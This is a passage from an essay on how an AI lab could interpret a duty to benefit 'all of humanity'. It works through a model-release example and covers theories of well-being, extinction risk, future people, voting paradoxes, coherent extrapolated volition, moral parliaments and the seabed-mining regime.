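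The Charter's phrase, "all of humanity", suggests instead that every person must gain, and in the example only waiting gives something to everyone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who both work at Google DeepMind, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology in general, including people who did nothing directly to develop it. They count a benefit as material only if a person is in a position to use it, so a free chatbot alone would not be enough for the two billion people who, by their figures, lack internet access. They accept that inventors may deserve a larger share, but hold that nobody may claim the whole benefit.

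The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025), which advised OpenAI on its nonprofit, heard enthusiasm for the mission but also questions about how it could work where "'all' too often ends up meaning 'some'".

A weaker reading is that the mission must leave no one worse off. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use the example of the Chamberlens to show how little this can require. In the early 1600s, this family of barber-surgeons in London developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, then kept them secret for more than three generations. Their work produced a net benefit and left nobody worse off, but it would be strange to say that they had benefited all of humanity. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt, which one of its engineers invented in 1959, without paying royalties.

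Whether anyone is worse off also depends on the baseline. Waiting leaves nobody worse off than they are now, but it leaves 5 billion people 1.5 units each worse off than they would be after release. The present is the natural baseline if the lab controls what happens next. But if a rival is about to release a similar model anyway, the 3 billion people will each lose their unit whatever the lab decides.

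Sharing the gains could remove much of the conflict between these readings. If the lab could spread the net gain from release evenly, everyone would get 0.875 units, which is more than anyone gets from waiting. One possible way for OpenAI to share gains is through its Foundation. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that both the business and the Foundation would advance the mission, and valued the Foundation's stake in the business at about $130 billion. That is about $16 for each person on Earth, too little to replace a translator's income. The Foundation could do more by concentrating on the people who lose most, but they would still be worse off until the money reached them.

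Another reading requires the worst-off people to gain the most. Whether release meets this requirement depends on which 3 billion people lose, and the totals do not show that. If they are the world's poorest, release takes from them and gives to the better off. If they are the richest, release gives everyone else four times as much as waiting would.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that concern for the worst-off generally favours launching superintelligence sooner. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a risky launch and more to gain, and many cannot wait. This assumes that the new medicine superintelligence makes possible would reach them, and Bostrom leaves most questions about who gets what outside his paper. He also shows that the answer depends on how one measures being badly off. If the worst-off are those with the fewest years left,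 the old have the stronger claim, which favours an early launch, but if they are those who have lived the fewest years so far, the young do, and they can wait.

Finally, the mission might require a lab to respect people's rights regardless of the total benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat human rights partly as limits on how anyone may use a technology, and they would restrict AI that helps authoritarian states watch their citizens. In the example, whether the lab may release the model then depends on why the 3 billion people lose. If their customers prefer the model's work, probably nobody has violated their rights. If governments use the model to read these people's private messages, releasing it would fail this test even with a total of +7 billion. Rights can also support a claim to receive something, such as a drug that is the only way to stop an epidemic. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe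 such claims as strong, but only until people's basic needs are met.

### What is good for a person?

The example also assumes that someone can measure what each person gains. On one account, people benefit when they get what they want. Economists came to favor this account because they could infer wants from choices, whereas pleasure and pain are hard to measure. A lab has the same reason to favor it, since it can count subscriptions and daily users.

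People can want things that are bad for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a boy who holds a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at his mother for forbidding him to go to a nightclub. It also describes a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning, and going without causes severe suffering. Because the drug is free and always available, the user will satisfy thousands of extra desires, but this gives nobody a reason to start taking it. If a lab measured benefit by use, it would likewise count an app that people feel compelled to open every few minutes as beneficial.

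On a second account, people benefit when they get what they would want if they were fully informed. This better handles the case of an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could become a cook or a gardener, but he stays because he has no idea what those lives are like. He might have been happier outside. Most people are in a similar position about AGI, because nobody has lived with it. A harder case is John Rawls's example of a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her, and others find that absurd.

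On the third account, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. These might include knowledge and friendship, or only pleasure. If only pleasure counts, a lab could in principle fulfil its mission with Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives its users any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, without their actually doing it. Most people who reject the machine think that actually doing things matters as well. But someone has to decide what else belongs on the list, and it is not obvious why an AI company should decide that for everyone else.

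A lab can move from the second account to the third without noticing. On the usual version of the informed-desire theory, a person benefits only from getting something she actually wants. If a lab gives people something they do not want, because it believes they would want it if they knew more, it is relying on its own view of what is good for them.

These differences can change the result of the example. Suppose that 1 billion of the 5 billion people who gain from release are counted as gaining only because they use the model constantly, and that they would consider themselves 1 unit worse off if they understood its effects on them. Then 4 billion people would gain 2 units each and 4 billion would lose 1, so the total would fall to +4 billion, the same as waiting.

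### Adding a risk of extinction

Now suppose that release also adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of human extinction, which waiting would avoid. In an extinction, each of the 8 billion people alive today would lose 1,000 units. The expected loss is therefore 0.8 billion units, which lowers the expected total for release from 7 billion to 6.2 billion, still higher than the total for waiting.

But extinction would also prevent future people from being born. If 80 billion people would otherwise be born, and each life is worth 1,000 units, the risk subtracts another 8 billion units from the expected value of release. That value is then minus 1.8 billion units, so waiting is clearly better.

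Both results assume the same model with the same effects on living people. The ranking reverses because of the number of future lives and the decision to give each of them full weight. Waiting beats release once the sum includes more than 22 billion future lives. The ranking also depends on the value assigned to each life. At 3,750 units instead of 1,000, release would only tie with waiting even if the sum left out future people.

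The calculation also treats a small chance of losing everything as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size. Many people are more cautious. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged. A board that shared their caution would give the extinction risk more weight than the example does.

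### People who do not exist yet

Some philosophers would leave out the 80 billion future people. They hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, a view known as the person-affecting intuition. People who never exist cannot suffer from missing out. Jan Narveson wrote that morality favours "making people happy" but is neutral about "making happy people".

Bostrom's paper shows how much risk this view can justify. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, then launching it increases life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If medical progress added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom does not recommend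 accepting such risks, and he leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), by Binder, found that it could be rational for humanity to accept even a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. This creates an unusual conflict of interest for a lab, because an executive who hopes to live for centuries has a personal reason to deploy AGI earlier than a fiduciary for future generations would, even if he owns no shares.

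Leaving future people out has consequences that most people find hard to accept. Roberts (2024) explains why in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, using a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A community can conserve its natural resources or use them up. If it uses them up, life will be slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. Using them up seems wrong. But the choice also changes how people live, whom they meet and when they conceive children, so after two centuries almost everyone alive will be someone who would not otherwise have existed. Parfit asked how many people could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. If these later people's lives are still worth living, they cannot complain that the choice made them worse off.

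A widely used AI model would probably affect who is born as much as railways did. A lab could therefore make life in the 2200s worse without making any particular person worse off, because the people alive then would not otherwise have been born. If the mission requires only that no one be made worse off, it would permit this.

One response is to add up well-being regardless of whose it is. This explains what is wrong with using up the resources, but it leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The 8 billion people in the example have lives worth 8 trillion units in total. A lab that maximised the total would have to prefer a world of 9 trillion people whose lives were worth 1 unit each, and so barely worth living, because its total would be higher.

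Other philosophers combine both kinds of value, or argue that a choice can wrong people without making them worse off. Others say the wrong lies in the decision-maker's motives and intentions. This last approach suits a fiduciary because a board that ignored the distant future to protect a profitable launch would have done wrong no matter who was later born.

A duty to a purpose avoids part of the problem, because it does not depend on who will be born. OpenAI promises in its Charter to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity", and extinction would harm humanity even if no unborn person counts as a victim. But the purpose does not specify how much weight to give future people.

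Some decision-makers reduce that weight by discounting, which means valuing a benefit less the later it comes. Suppose the 80 billion people would live, on average, a century from now. At a discount rate of 1% a year, each of their lives counts for about 37% of a present life, and release scores 3.2 billion, which is less than waiting. At 1.5%, each counts for about 23%, and release scores 4.4 billion, which is more than waiting. The choice therefore depends on a difference of half a percentage point that few members of the public would ever hear about.

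Pure time preference means caring less about something only because it comes later. It is separate from ordinary reasons to discount, such as doubt that a benefit will ever arrive. Among people alive today, it often favours waiting to launch superintelligence, because the risk of dying in the launch is near and the extra centuries of life that might follow are far away. Between generations, it favours launching sooner, because it gives less weight to the losses of people not yet born. Pure time preference is hard to reconcile with a trustee's duty of impartiality, under which the widow's stepchildren matter even though their share comes later.

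### Animals and other minds

Taken literally, "humanity" excludes animals. A director who wanted to spend the Foundation's money on animals would have to explain how people would benefit. This would often be easy, since many people care about animals, and animals can pass diseases to humans. But the moral argument is harder to limit to humans. If pain is bad because of how it feels, as hedonists believe, then it is bad for a pig too. Suppose release also made 20 billion farm animals worse off by 0.2 units each. If their losses counted, the total would fall from 7 billion to 3 billion, below the total for waiting.

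The same argument would apply to AI systems if any of them could feel. Bostrom considers digital minds important but leaves them out of his calculations as one of several "arcane" considerations. A lab could fulfill its legal duty to humanity and still seriously wrong minds that the duty doesn't cover.

### What shared interests can rule out

A lab could defend almost any decision by choosing whichever of these many readings suits it. This strengthens Latsonas's objection that a duty so broad cannot bind anyone. The best reply is that people who disagree about most of these questions still share a few vital interests, such as survival and basic liberty, which they need to pursue nearly anything else. For example, a trustee can know that a child needs food without knowing whether the child will want to study medicine or music.

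Survival passes this test well. An act that would kill everyone fails on all five readings of the mission. It also fails on all three accounts of a person's interests, since nearly everyone wants to live, would still want to if they knew more, and needs to be alive to enjoy anything good. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh similarly give five arguments for sharing technology's benefits. The arguments start from different moral premises, so a reader can reject some of them and still accept the conclusion.

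Basic liberty has slightly less support. If benefit means total pleasure, a dictator who used AI to keep everyone obedient and comfortable might count as benefiting humanity. Someone who cares about rights would object, and so would most people who want to run their own lives. The Charter covers this case separately by promising to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

These interests rule out some acts that a lab might find profitable. It could not sell a government a system for finding and jailing its critics, or publish a model after the lab's tests showed that the model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. But a lab cannot use vital interests to decide which languages to support first, how much to charge, or how to weigh a patient's gain against a translator's loss. In the original example, before the extinction risk is added, neither release nor waiting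 has to threaten anyone's survival or liberty, so the reply gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### When people disagree about the risk

Vital interests give less guidance when people agree that survival matters but disagree about what threatens it. Bostrom stresses that about 170,000 people die every day and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this kind of argument for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI could kill him before he turns 65. The two disagree about the danger, and perhaps also about whether "survival" means the survival of each living person or of humanity as a whole.

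The table repeats the release example with three estimates of the extra risk of extinction. Totals are in billions of units, and waiting scores +4.0 in every case.

| Extra risk from release | Present people only | With 80 billion future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | +6.9 | +6.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | +6.2 | −1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.0 | −81.0 |

Release is the better choice at the lowest estimate of the risk and the worse choice at the highest, whether or not future people count. The dispute about future people changes the decision only if the risk is between about 1 in 29,000 and 1 in 2,700. Outside that range, directors who disagreed about release would do so because they estimated the risk differently, not because they held different views about future people.

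A shared interest in survival at least gives a lab a duty to investigate. In one of Bostrom's models, nobody knows at first how dangerous a new system is, and the lab tests it repeatedly as safety work proceeds. The best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. A lab that refused to test, or launched regardless of the results, could hardly claim to take anyone's survival seriously.

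Testing works best for large risks. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe fails half of its tests, so the danger soon becomes obvious. But the tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and the risks in the table are far smaller. To be reasonably confident that a risk was below 1 in 1,000, a lab using tests of this kind would need about 3,000 passes in a row. A lab is unlikely to have that many independent tests of whether its model would cause a catastrophe.

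The directors would have to rely on judgment instead, and careful people's estimates could still differ by a factor of ten or more. A shared interest in survival would not settle whose estimate to use or how much risk the directors should accept on everyone else's behalf. They could ask the public, but combining many people's views into one decision produces its own paradoxes.

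## Can humanity's many views be combined into one voice?

If a lab's directors asked everyone, they would need a rule for combining about eight billion answers into one. A procedure or body could give humanity a common voice if people could fairly treat its output as what humanity wants or judges. The directors could look for such a voice by holding votes on policies or on the judgements behind them, working out what people would agree to under better conditions, or having representatives of different moral views bargain with each other.

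### Voting on policies

Suppose a lab has trained a powerful model and humanity must choose between three policies. Under "Open", the lab publishes the model's weights so that anyone can run it. Under "Staged", the lab keeps the weights and admits users gradually, starting with those it has vetted. Under "Pause", nobody uses the model until researchers have done more safety work. Humanity is divided into three blocs of equal size.

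| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | Open | Staged | Pause |
| Cautious | Staged | Pause | Open |
| Egalitarians | Pause | Open | Staged |

The egalitarians' ranking makes sense for people who mainly fear that one company will control the technology. They would prefer that nobody had the model, but if anyone has it, they want everyone to have it.

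The enthusiasts and the egalitarians prefer open to staged, so open wins that vote by two to one. Staged beats pause by the same margin, with the votes of the enthusiasts and the cautious. But pause also beats open, because the cautious and the egalitarians prefer pause. Every policy loses to another by two to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle, although no individual's do. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

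The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a better voting rule cannot remove the problem entirely. He considered rules that take everyone's rankings and produce a single ranking for the group, and he set five conditions:

1. The rule works for any rankings that people might have.
2. The result is always a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
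4. There is no one person whose preferences always prevail over everyone else's.
5. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow showed that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. Majority voting on pairs of options fails the second condition, as the three blocs show. The Borda count, another well-known rule, gives each option points for its place on each ballot. It avoids cycles but fails the fifth condition.

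Suppose 60 of 100 voters rank open first, staged second and pause third, and the other 40 rank staged first, pause second and open third. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, staged wins with 240 points to open's 220. Now suppose the 40 decide that pause is worse than open and swap the two on their ballots. Open then wins by 260 to 240, although nobody has changed their mind about whether open is better than staged. The 40 could also have dishonestly ranked open last to help staged win. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Borda is said to have replied to this objection that he intended his scheme for honest people.

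One way out is to give up the first condition, because people's rankings often follow a pattern. The three policies run from the most permissive (open) to the most restrictive (pause), with staged in between. If everyone has a favourite policy and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction, their preferences are "single-peaked". Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of people have such preferences, majority voting never produces a cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins. For example, if the egalitarians ranked staged above open, staged would beat both other policies.

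But the egalitarians prefer both ends of the line to the middle. Reordering the policies would not help, because rankings that form Condorcet's cycle are not single-peaked on any ordering of the options (Morreau 2014, *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*). Discussion might help, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from 2013 that it sometimes moves people's preferences closer to a single-peaked pattern. But AI policy is a hard case because people disagree about how dangerous a model is, who should control it and who should profit from it, and their position on one of these questions may not predict their position on another.

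Voters could also grade each policy on a five-point scale from "excellent" to "terrible", and the policy with the highest median grade would win. Suppose the enthusiasts grade staged "good", the cautious grade it "excellent" and the egalitarians grade it "poor", giving it a median of "good". If open and pause each receive one "excellent", one "acceptable" and one "terrible", their medians are only "acceptable" and staged wins, even though the rankings behind these grades still form a cycle. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover grading.

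Grading only works if people mean roughly the same thing by their grades. If the enthusiasts are harsh graders who say "acceptable" where others would say "good", the staged option could lose its lead because of their word choice. A global ballot would need equivalent grades in hundreds of languages. Asking people to rate the strength of their preferences in numbers raises the same difficulty. Amartya Sen showed that such numbers avoid an impossibility result only if they can be compared between people. In the earlier example of releasing a model or waiting, the "units" of well-being were assumed to be comparable in this way.

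Arrow's theorem rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, but it leaves room for methods that work for most of the sets that actually occur. The political scientist William Riker therefore seems to have gone too far when he concluded from the theorem that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. The theorem is a more serious problem for a lab that claims to know what humanity wants. On some questions every policy will lose to another by a large majority, so a lab and its critics could each truthfully say that most people prefer their policy to an alternative.

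### Voting on judgements

The directors could ask people about the facts and principles behind a decision rather than the decision itself. Suppose three judges must decide whether a lab may release a model. They agree that it may do so only if the model is safe enough and its benefits are widely shared.

| Judge | Is it safe enough? | Are the benefits widely shared? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
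| Amara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bruno | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge has reasoned correctly, but as a group they hold that the model is safe enough, that its benefits are widely shared, that these two conditions are sufficient for release, and yet that the lab may not release it. The lab may go ahead if the judges vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from the results, but not if they vote on the conclusion directly.

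List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002). They also give a more extreme case, in which three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The purchase makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can afford to forgo the rise. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so each point has a two-to-one majority. Voting on each point separately would commit the workers to a purchase that all three oppose.

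List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that accept any combination of consistent individual views, give everyone's judgement the same weight and treat every question in the same way. No such rule can guarantee both that the group will answer every question and that its answers will be consistent with each other. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), they later compared this theorem with Arrow's and found that the two are related, although neither follows trivially from the other.

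Groups can escape the dilemma, but doing so has drawbacks. They can let one person decide, but then the others lose their equal say. They can require a larger majority. For three linked questions, List and Pettit give the threshold as more than two thirds, which on a panel of three means unanimity, so Amara, Bruno and Chen would have no collective view on anything. Groups can also talk until their views converge. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that a group avoids the paradox if its members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of those who say no.

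Many groups settle the premises first and accept what follows. This suits a body with a written purpose, and List and Pettit include trusts and associations bound by a charter among the groups that face the dilemma. The OpenAI Foundation's board could adopt a rule to vote separately on whether a release is safe and whether it serves the mission, and then follow the results. The board would sometimes have to do what most of its members opposed, but its decisions would fit the reasons it gave for them.

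Humanity has not adopted any such rule, so it is hard to treat as a single agent. A person who notices that her beliefs conflict can revise one of them, but eight billion people have no shared way to notice a conflict or decide which belief to give up. The problem also builds up over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. The first two votes limit what it can consistently decide in the third, whatever its members then prefer.

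A lab could exploit this without lying. It could commission one poll showing that most people consider its model safe enough and another showing that most people expect its benefits to be widely shared, then conclude that humanity supports release. Yet most people might say in a third poll that they oppose release.

### What people would agree to

Many philosophers have asked what people would agree to under idealised conditions instead of counting their actual views. Contractualists hold that a principle is justified if suitably placed people would agree to it, or could not reasonably reject it.

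In 1971 John Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, talented or not, religious or not. Rawls thought they would guard against the worst outcomes, because the choice would govern their whole lives and they would not know the odds. They would choose equal basic liberties, and would accept economic inequalities only if these made the worst-off as well off as possible.

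In the release example, the choice depends on how cautious people behind the veil are. Release gives 5 billion people 2 units of well-being each and takes 1 unit from each of 3 billion others, while waiting gives everyone half a unit. Someone behind the veil who cared most about the worst result would choose to wait, since waiting guarantees a gain and release might bring a loss. The economist John Harsanyi replied to Rawls that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest average. They would then choose release. Rawls intended his principles for the basic institutions of a single society and later rejected applying his principle about the worst-off to the whole world. Using them to schedule a lab's product launch would take them far beyond that purpose.

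In T. M. Scanlon's 1998 version, which has no veil of ignorance, an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that someone could reasonably reject, assuming everyone is looking for principles others could accept. People raise objections as individuals, and small complaints do not add up to a large one. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician at a television station is trapped and suffering painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon holds that they should interrupt it, however many people are watching. By the same reasoning, a lab could not justify gravely harming one person for the convenience of a billion others.

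Scanlon's test gives a less clear answer in the release example. Waiting would leave each person who loses from release 1.5 units better off and each person who gains from it 1.5 units worse off, so their individual complaints are the same size. Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to break a tie, which would favour release. But he also gives more weight to the complaints of people who are badly off, so those who lose could reasonably object if they are poor.

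Nobody actually agrees to anything in these thought experiments. Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The objection matters for a lab because its directors could go through the whole exercise without consulting anyone else. The exercise might improve their reasoning by making them consider a translator's complaint as well as the total benefit, but it would not authorize them to decide on the translator's behalf.

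### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for programmers to give a superintelligent AI if they ever learned how to build one safely. The AI should predict what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. He did not want programmers to write their own moral principles into it, since they would probably get some of them wrong.

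He begins with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his "volition" is B, because he would have chosen B if he had known. The AI would extend this idea to everyone and to much harder questions. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were closer to the people they wished to be. For example, if Fred wanted to kill Steve out of hatred but also wished to become someone who doesn't hate, the AI would leave the killing out of his volition. It would also predict how people would influence each other if they "had grown up farther together".

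Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong with these predictions. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is. "Muddle" is how much it contradicts itself. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

Extrapolated wishes are coherent when many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. This differs from a majority vote because, Yudkowsky says, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might override a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Before he published, however, he began to worry that rules requiring compromise would be hard to remove later, and he was no longer sure they belonged in the initial design.

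In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI should leave humanity's options open where people would still disagree. If the predictions became too chaotic, it should stop and call a programmer, or shut down, instead of guessing. He accepts that humanity might not want anything coherent.

He hoped for better, partly because many disputes rest on factual mistakes. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side wants the other to lose, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King reinforce each other. This is a conjecture, and there is some evidence against it. Philosophers who study whether future people count have heard most of the arguments on every side, and they still disagree, though they might converge if they thought for much longer.

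Yudkowsky held that the programmers should have no more say over the outcome than anyone else. But they would have to choose the starting definition of volition, and he acknowledged that different starting points might lead to different results. He suggested that they might need a "Last Judge", a person who would review the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop the process. If the outcome was unacceptable, the programmers could try another definition, but he thought they should stop after about three attempts, because by sixteen they would just be looking for a result they liked.

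The most troubling case he considers is one in which 80% of humanity, even after extrapolation, would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He calls this "a real possibility" but still refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting design. If he wrote ten rights, he says, he would get at least three wrong. A designer who wanted to protect everyone's survival and basic liberty from the start would have to reject his advice and decide something on humanity's behalf.

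Coherent extrapolated volition offers little help to the directors of a lab today. It needs an AI that can model billions of minds and that people can trust with the result, so directors cannot use it to decide whether to build such an AI. They also cannot do the extrapolating themselves. Yudkowsky warns that people who try to help a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because humans predict each other badly and are too inclined to interfere with others "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. A board that overrode public opposition because it expected people to thank it later would be ignoring this warning.

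### A parliament of moral views

The directors could treat the decision as a negotiation between different views instead of looking for one that everyone would share. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Bostrom's idea for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain, trade votes and propose compromises, and she does what the parliament decides.

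Newberry and Ord use the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, and splits the rest between three views that forbid or discourage some kinds of meat. With these same beliefs, she orders different dishes depending on the rule she uses to combine them. If she follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders pork pie. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders linguine with clams, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. If she also considers how serious each mistake would be, she probably orders lentil curry.

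Applying the parliament to humanity would mean giving seats to moral views in proportion to the number of people who hold them, a step Newberry and Ord do not take. But the share of people who hold a view is not the probability that it is true. Such a parliament would represent humanity's disagreement fairly but would not necessarily get closer to the right answer.

Newberry and Ord favour a voting rule that gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the vote, so a majority cannot simply ignore a minority. The rule also determines what happens if talks fail, which strongly affects the bargaining.

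Suppose 60% of the delegates want immediate release and 40% want to wait. Each side scores the outcomes on its own scale, giving 10 to its favourite and 0 to the other side's. The first side gives a staged release 8, and the second gives it 7. The table shows what each side can expect if talks fail, under three rules.

| If talks fail | Release side expects | Waiting side expects | Who prefers the staged release? |
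|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery weighted by votes | 6 | 4 | Both |
| The majority decides | 10 | 0 | Only the waiting side |
| No release without agreement | 0 | 10 | Only the release side |

The two sides would agree on the staged release only if the alternative were a lottery. Reaching this result doesn't require comparing one side's scores with the other's, which is an advantage over ratings. But it holds only if the release side has between 30% and 80% of the seats. Above that range, the release side would prefer the lottery to the staged release, and below it, the waiting side would.

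A lab already has the model, so if talks with the public fail, its managers can usually still release it legally. Those who favour release therefore have little reason to compromise, even if the lab consults everyone. A lab that wanted real bargaining would first have to give up control over what happens if nobody agrees.

Lotteries are also a poor way to make irreversible decisions. If 1% of the delegates wanted a launch that would probably kill everyone, and nobody could bargain them out of it, the lottery would give them a 1% chance of getting it. When Bostrom sketched the parliament in 2009, he had imaginary delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, while the option with the most votes would actually win. This removes the danger from a tiny minority, but only if the delegates wrongly believe that a lottery decides, and real delegates would learn the truth after the first vote.

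When a decision is about money, dividing the money may be simpler. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations between the charities that different moral theories recommend, in proportion to one's confidence in each theory, and note that large philanthropists already do something similar. The OpenAI Foundation could divide its grants this way. Splitting would not work for a decision about whether to release a model's weights, because releasing only some of them would not satisfy both sides.

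### Who is counted

All of these methods need a list of members before they can start. A vote cannot settle who may vote, because someone must first decide who takes part in that vote.

How votes are allocated can easily change the result. In the United Nations General Assembly, where each country has one vote, India and China together have about 1% of the votes. They would have about 35% if each person had one vote. Both systems reflect common ideas of equality. Most elections also exclude children, who make up almost a third of the world's population and will live with AI longer than anyone else.

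Giving seats to future people would have a much greater effect. If 80 billion of them are expected, as in the earlier example, and each billion people get one seat, future people would have 80 of the parliament's 88 seats. Everyone alive today would share the other 8, or 9%. Future people could not choose their own delegates either, so whoever appointed those delegates would control the parliament. Without any seats, though, future people would depend entirely on the generosity of the living.

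Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and let them decide whether to extend membership, perhaps to chimpanzees. He considered giving each person a separate wish instead, but worried that an AI that respected only an infant's own extrapolated wishes might never let it grow up, because a six-month-old's mind may contain no wish to become an adult. He also thought that a collective could later choose to give individuals full control, but that the reverse would be impossible. This is a good reason to begin with a group, but it means that the group's initial members decide who joins.

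### Who sets the agenda

In the cycle between open, staged and pause, the order of the votes decides the winner. If the first vote is between open and staged, open wins and then loses to pause. If it is between staged and pause, staged wins and then loses to open. If it is between pause and open, pause wins and then loses to staged. A chair who knew people's preferences could get any of the three policies adopted by holding two fair votes. She could also leave one off the ballot, and without pause, for example, open would win.

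The same power exists in the other methods. In the discursive dilemma, the result depends on whether the group votes on the premises or the conclusion, and List and Pettit note that people often disagree about which questions should count as premises. Newberry and Ord take the options and the weights of the theories as given, and suggest using common sense to choose which motions the parliament considers. That may be enough for Kira's dinner, but it is much less satisfactory when a company with billions of dollars at stake decides what is sensible.

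A lab also shapes the agenda long before any vote. By the time it asks the public how to release a model, it has already decided to train the model, chosen what it should be good at, and spent the money. People who did not want the model built can then only vote for a pause. To have a real say, the public would need a way to put its own questions to the lab early enough for the answers to affect these decisions.

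### Deciding without a shared will

Perhaps humanity has no shared will on many of these questions. Rawls's distinction between a criminal trial and a series of fair bets helps here. A trial has a correct answer, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not, and even a perfectly fair trial can convict an innocent person. With fair bets, no distribution of the winnings is correct in advance, and whatever distribution results is fair as long as the players actually placed the bets.

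The choice between open and staged release may often be more like the bets, in that there is no answer humanity really wants. A fair vote could not discover such an answer, but it could still settle the matter in a way the losers have reason to accept. Rawls insisted that such a procedure makes an outcome fair only if people actually carry it out. Just as a casino cannot take a gambler's money on the grounds that he would probably have lost it, a lab cannot defend a release by saying that a fair global vote would have approved it.

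Decisions that threaten survival or basic liberty are more like the trial. Even after an honest debate, a majority could make a terrible mistake by voting for a launch that killed everyone. A fair procedure is therefore not enough, and directors with a duty to the mission would still have to refuse the launch.

People who lose a vote also have more reason to accept the result if they might win the next one. The public can lift a pause or widen a staged release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a reason to prefer policies that later voters could reverse, though not a decisive one, because delay also does permanent harm, for example to patients who die during a pause while waiting for a treatment.

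## Who has tried to speak for humanity, and what happened?

Governments have given one body the legal job of managing deep-seabed minerals on behalf of humanity. Its members have spent decades on questions that a lab's directors would also face, such as who votes and who gets the money. Other attempts are more modest. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, AI labs have asked members of the public how their models should behave, and the United Nations (UN) has set up a scientific panel and a regular forum on AI.

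### Minerals that belong to mankind

In 1982 governments agreed the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. In *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, Article 136 makes this seabed and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". Article 137 bars every state, company and person from appropriating any of it, and vests all rights in the resources "in mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act". The Authority is the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica. Article 140 requires mining to benefit mankind as a whole, with particular regard to developing countries and peoples without self-government, and requires the Authority to share the proceeds equitably.

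The treaty is much more definite than the Charter's sentence on fiduciary duty, because it names the body that must act for humanity and the property that body looks after. States also gave the Authority its role, so it did not appoint itself. But the treaty does not specify what would benefit mankind in a particular case, so much depends on how the Authority makes decisions.

### Who votes

The Authority's members are the parties to the convention, about 170 countries and the European Union. Under Article 159 (IMOA, *Section 4. The Authority*), each member has one representative and one vote in the Assembly, so Nauru, with about 12,000 people, has the same voting power there as India.

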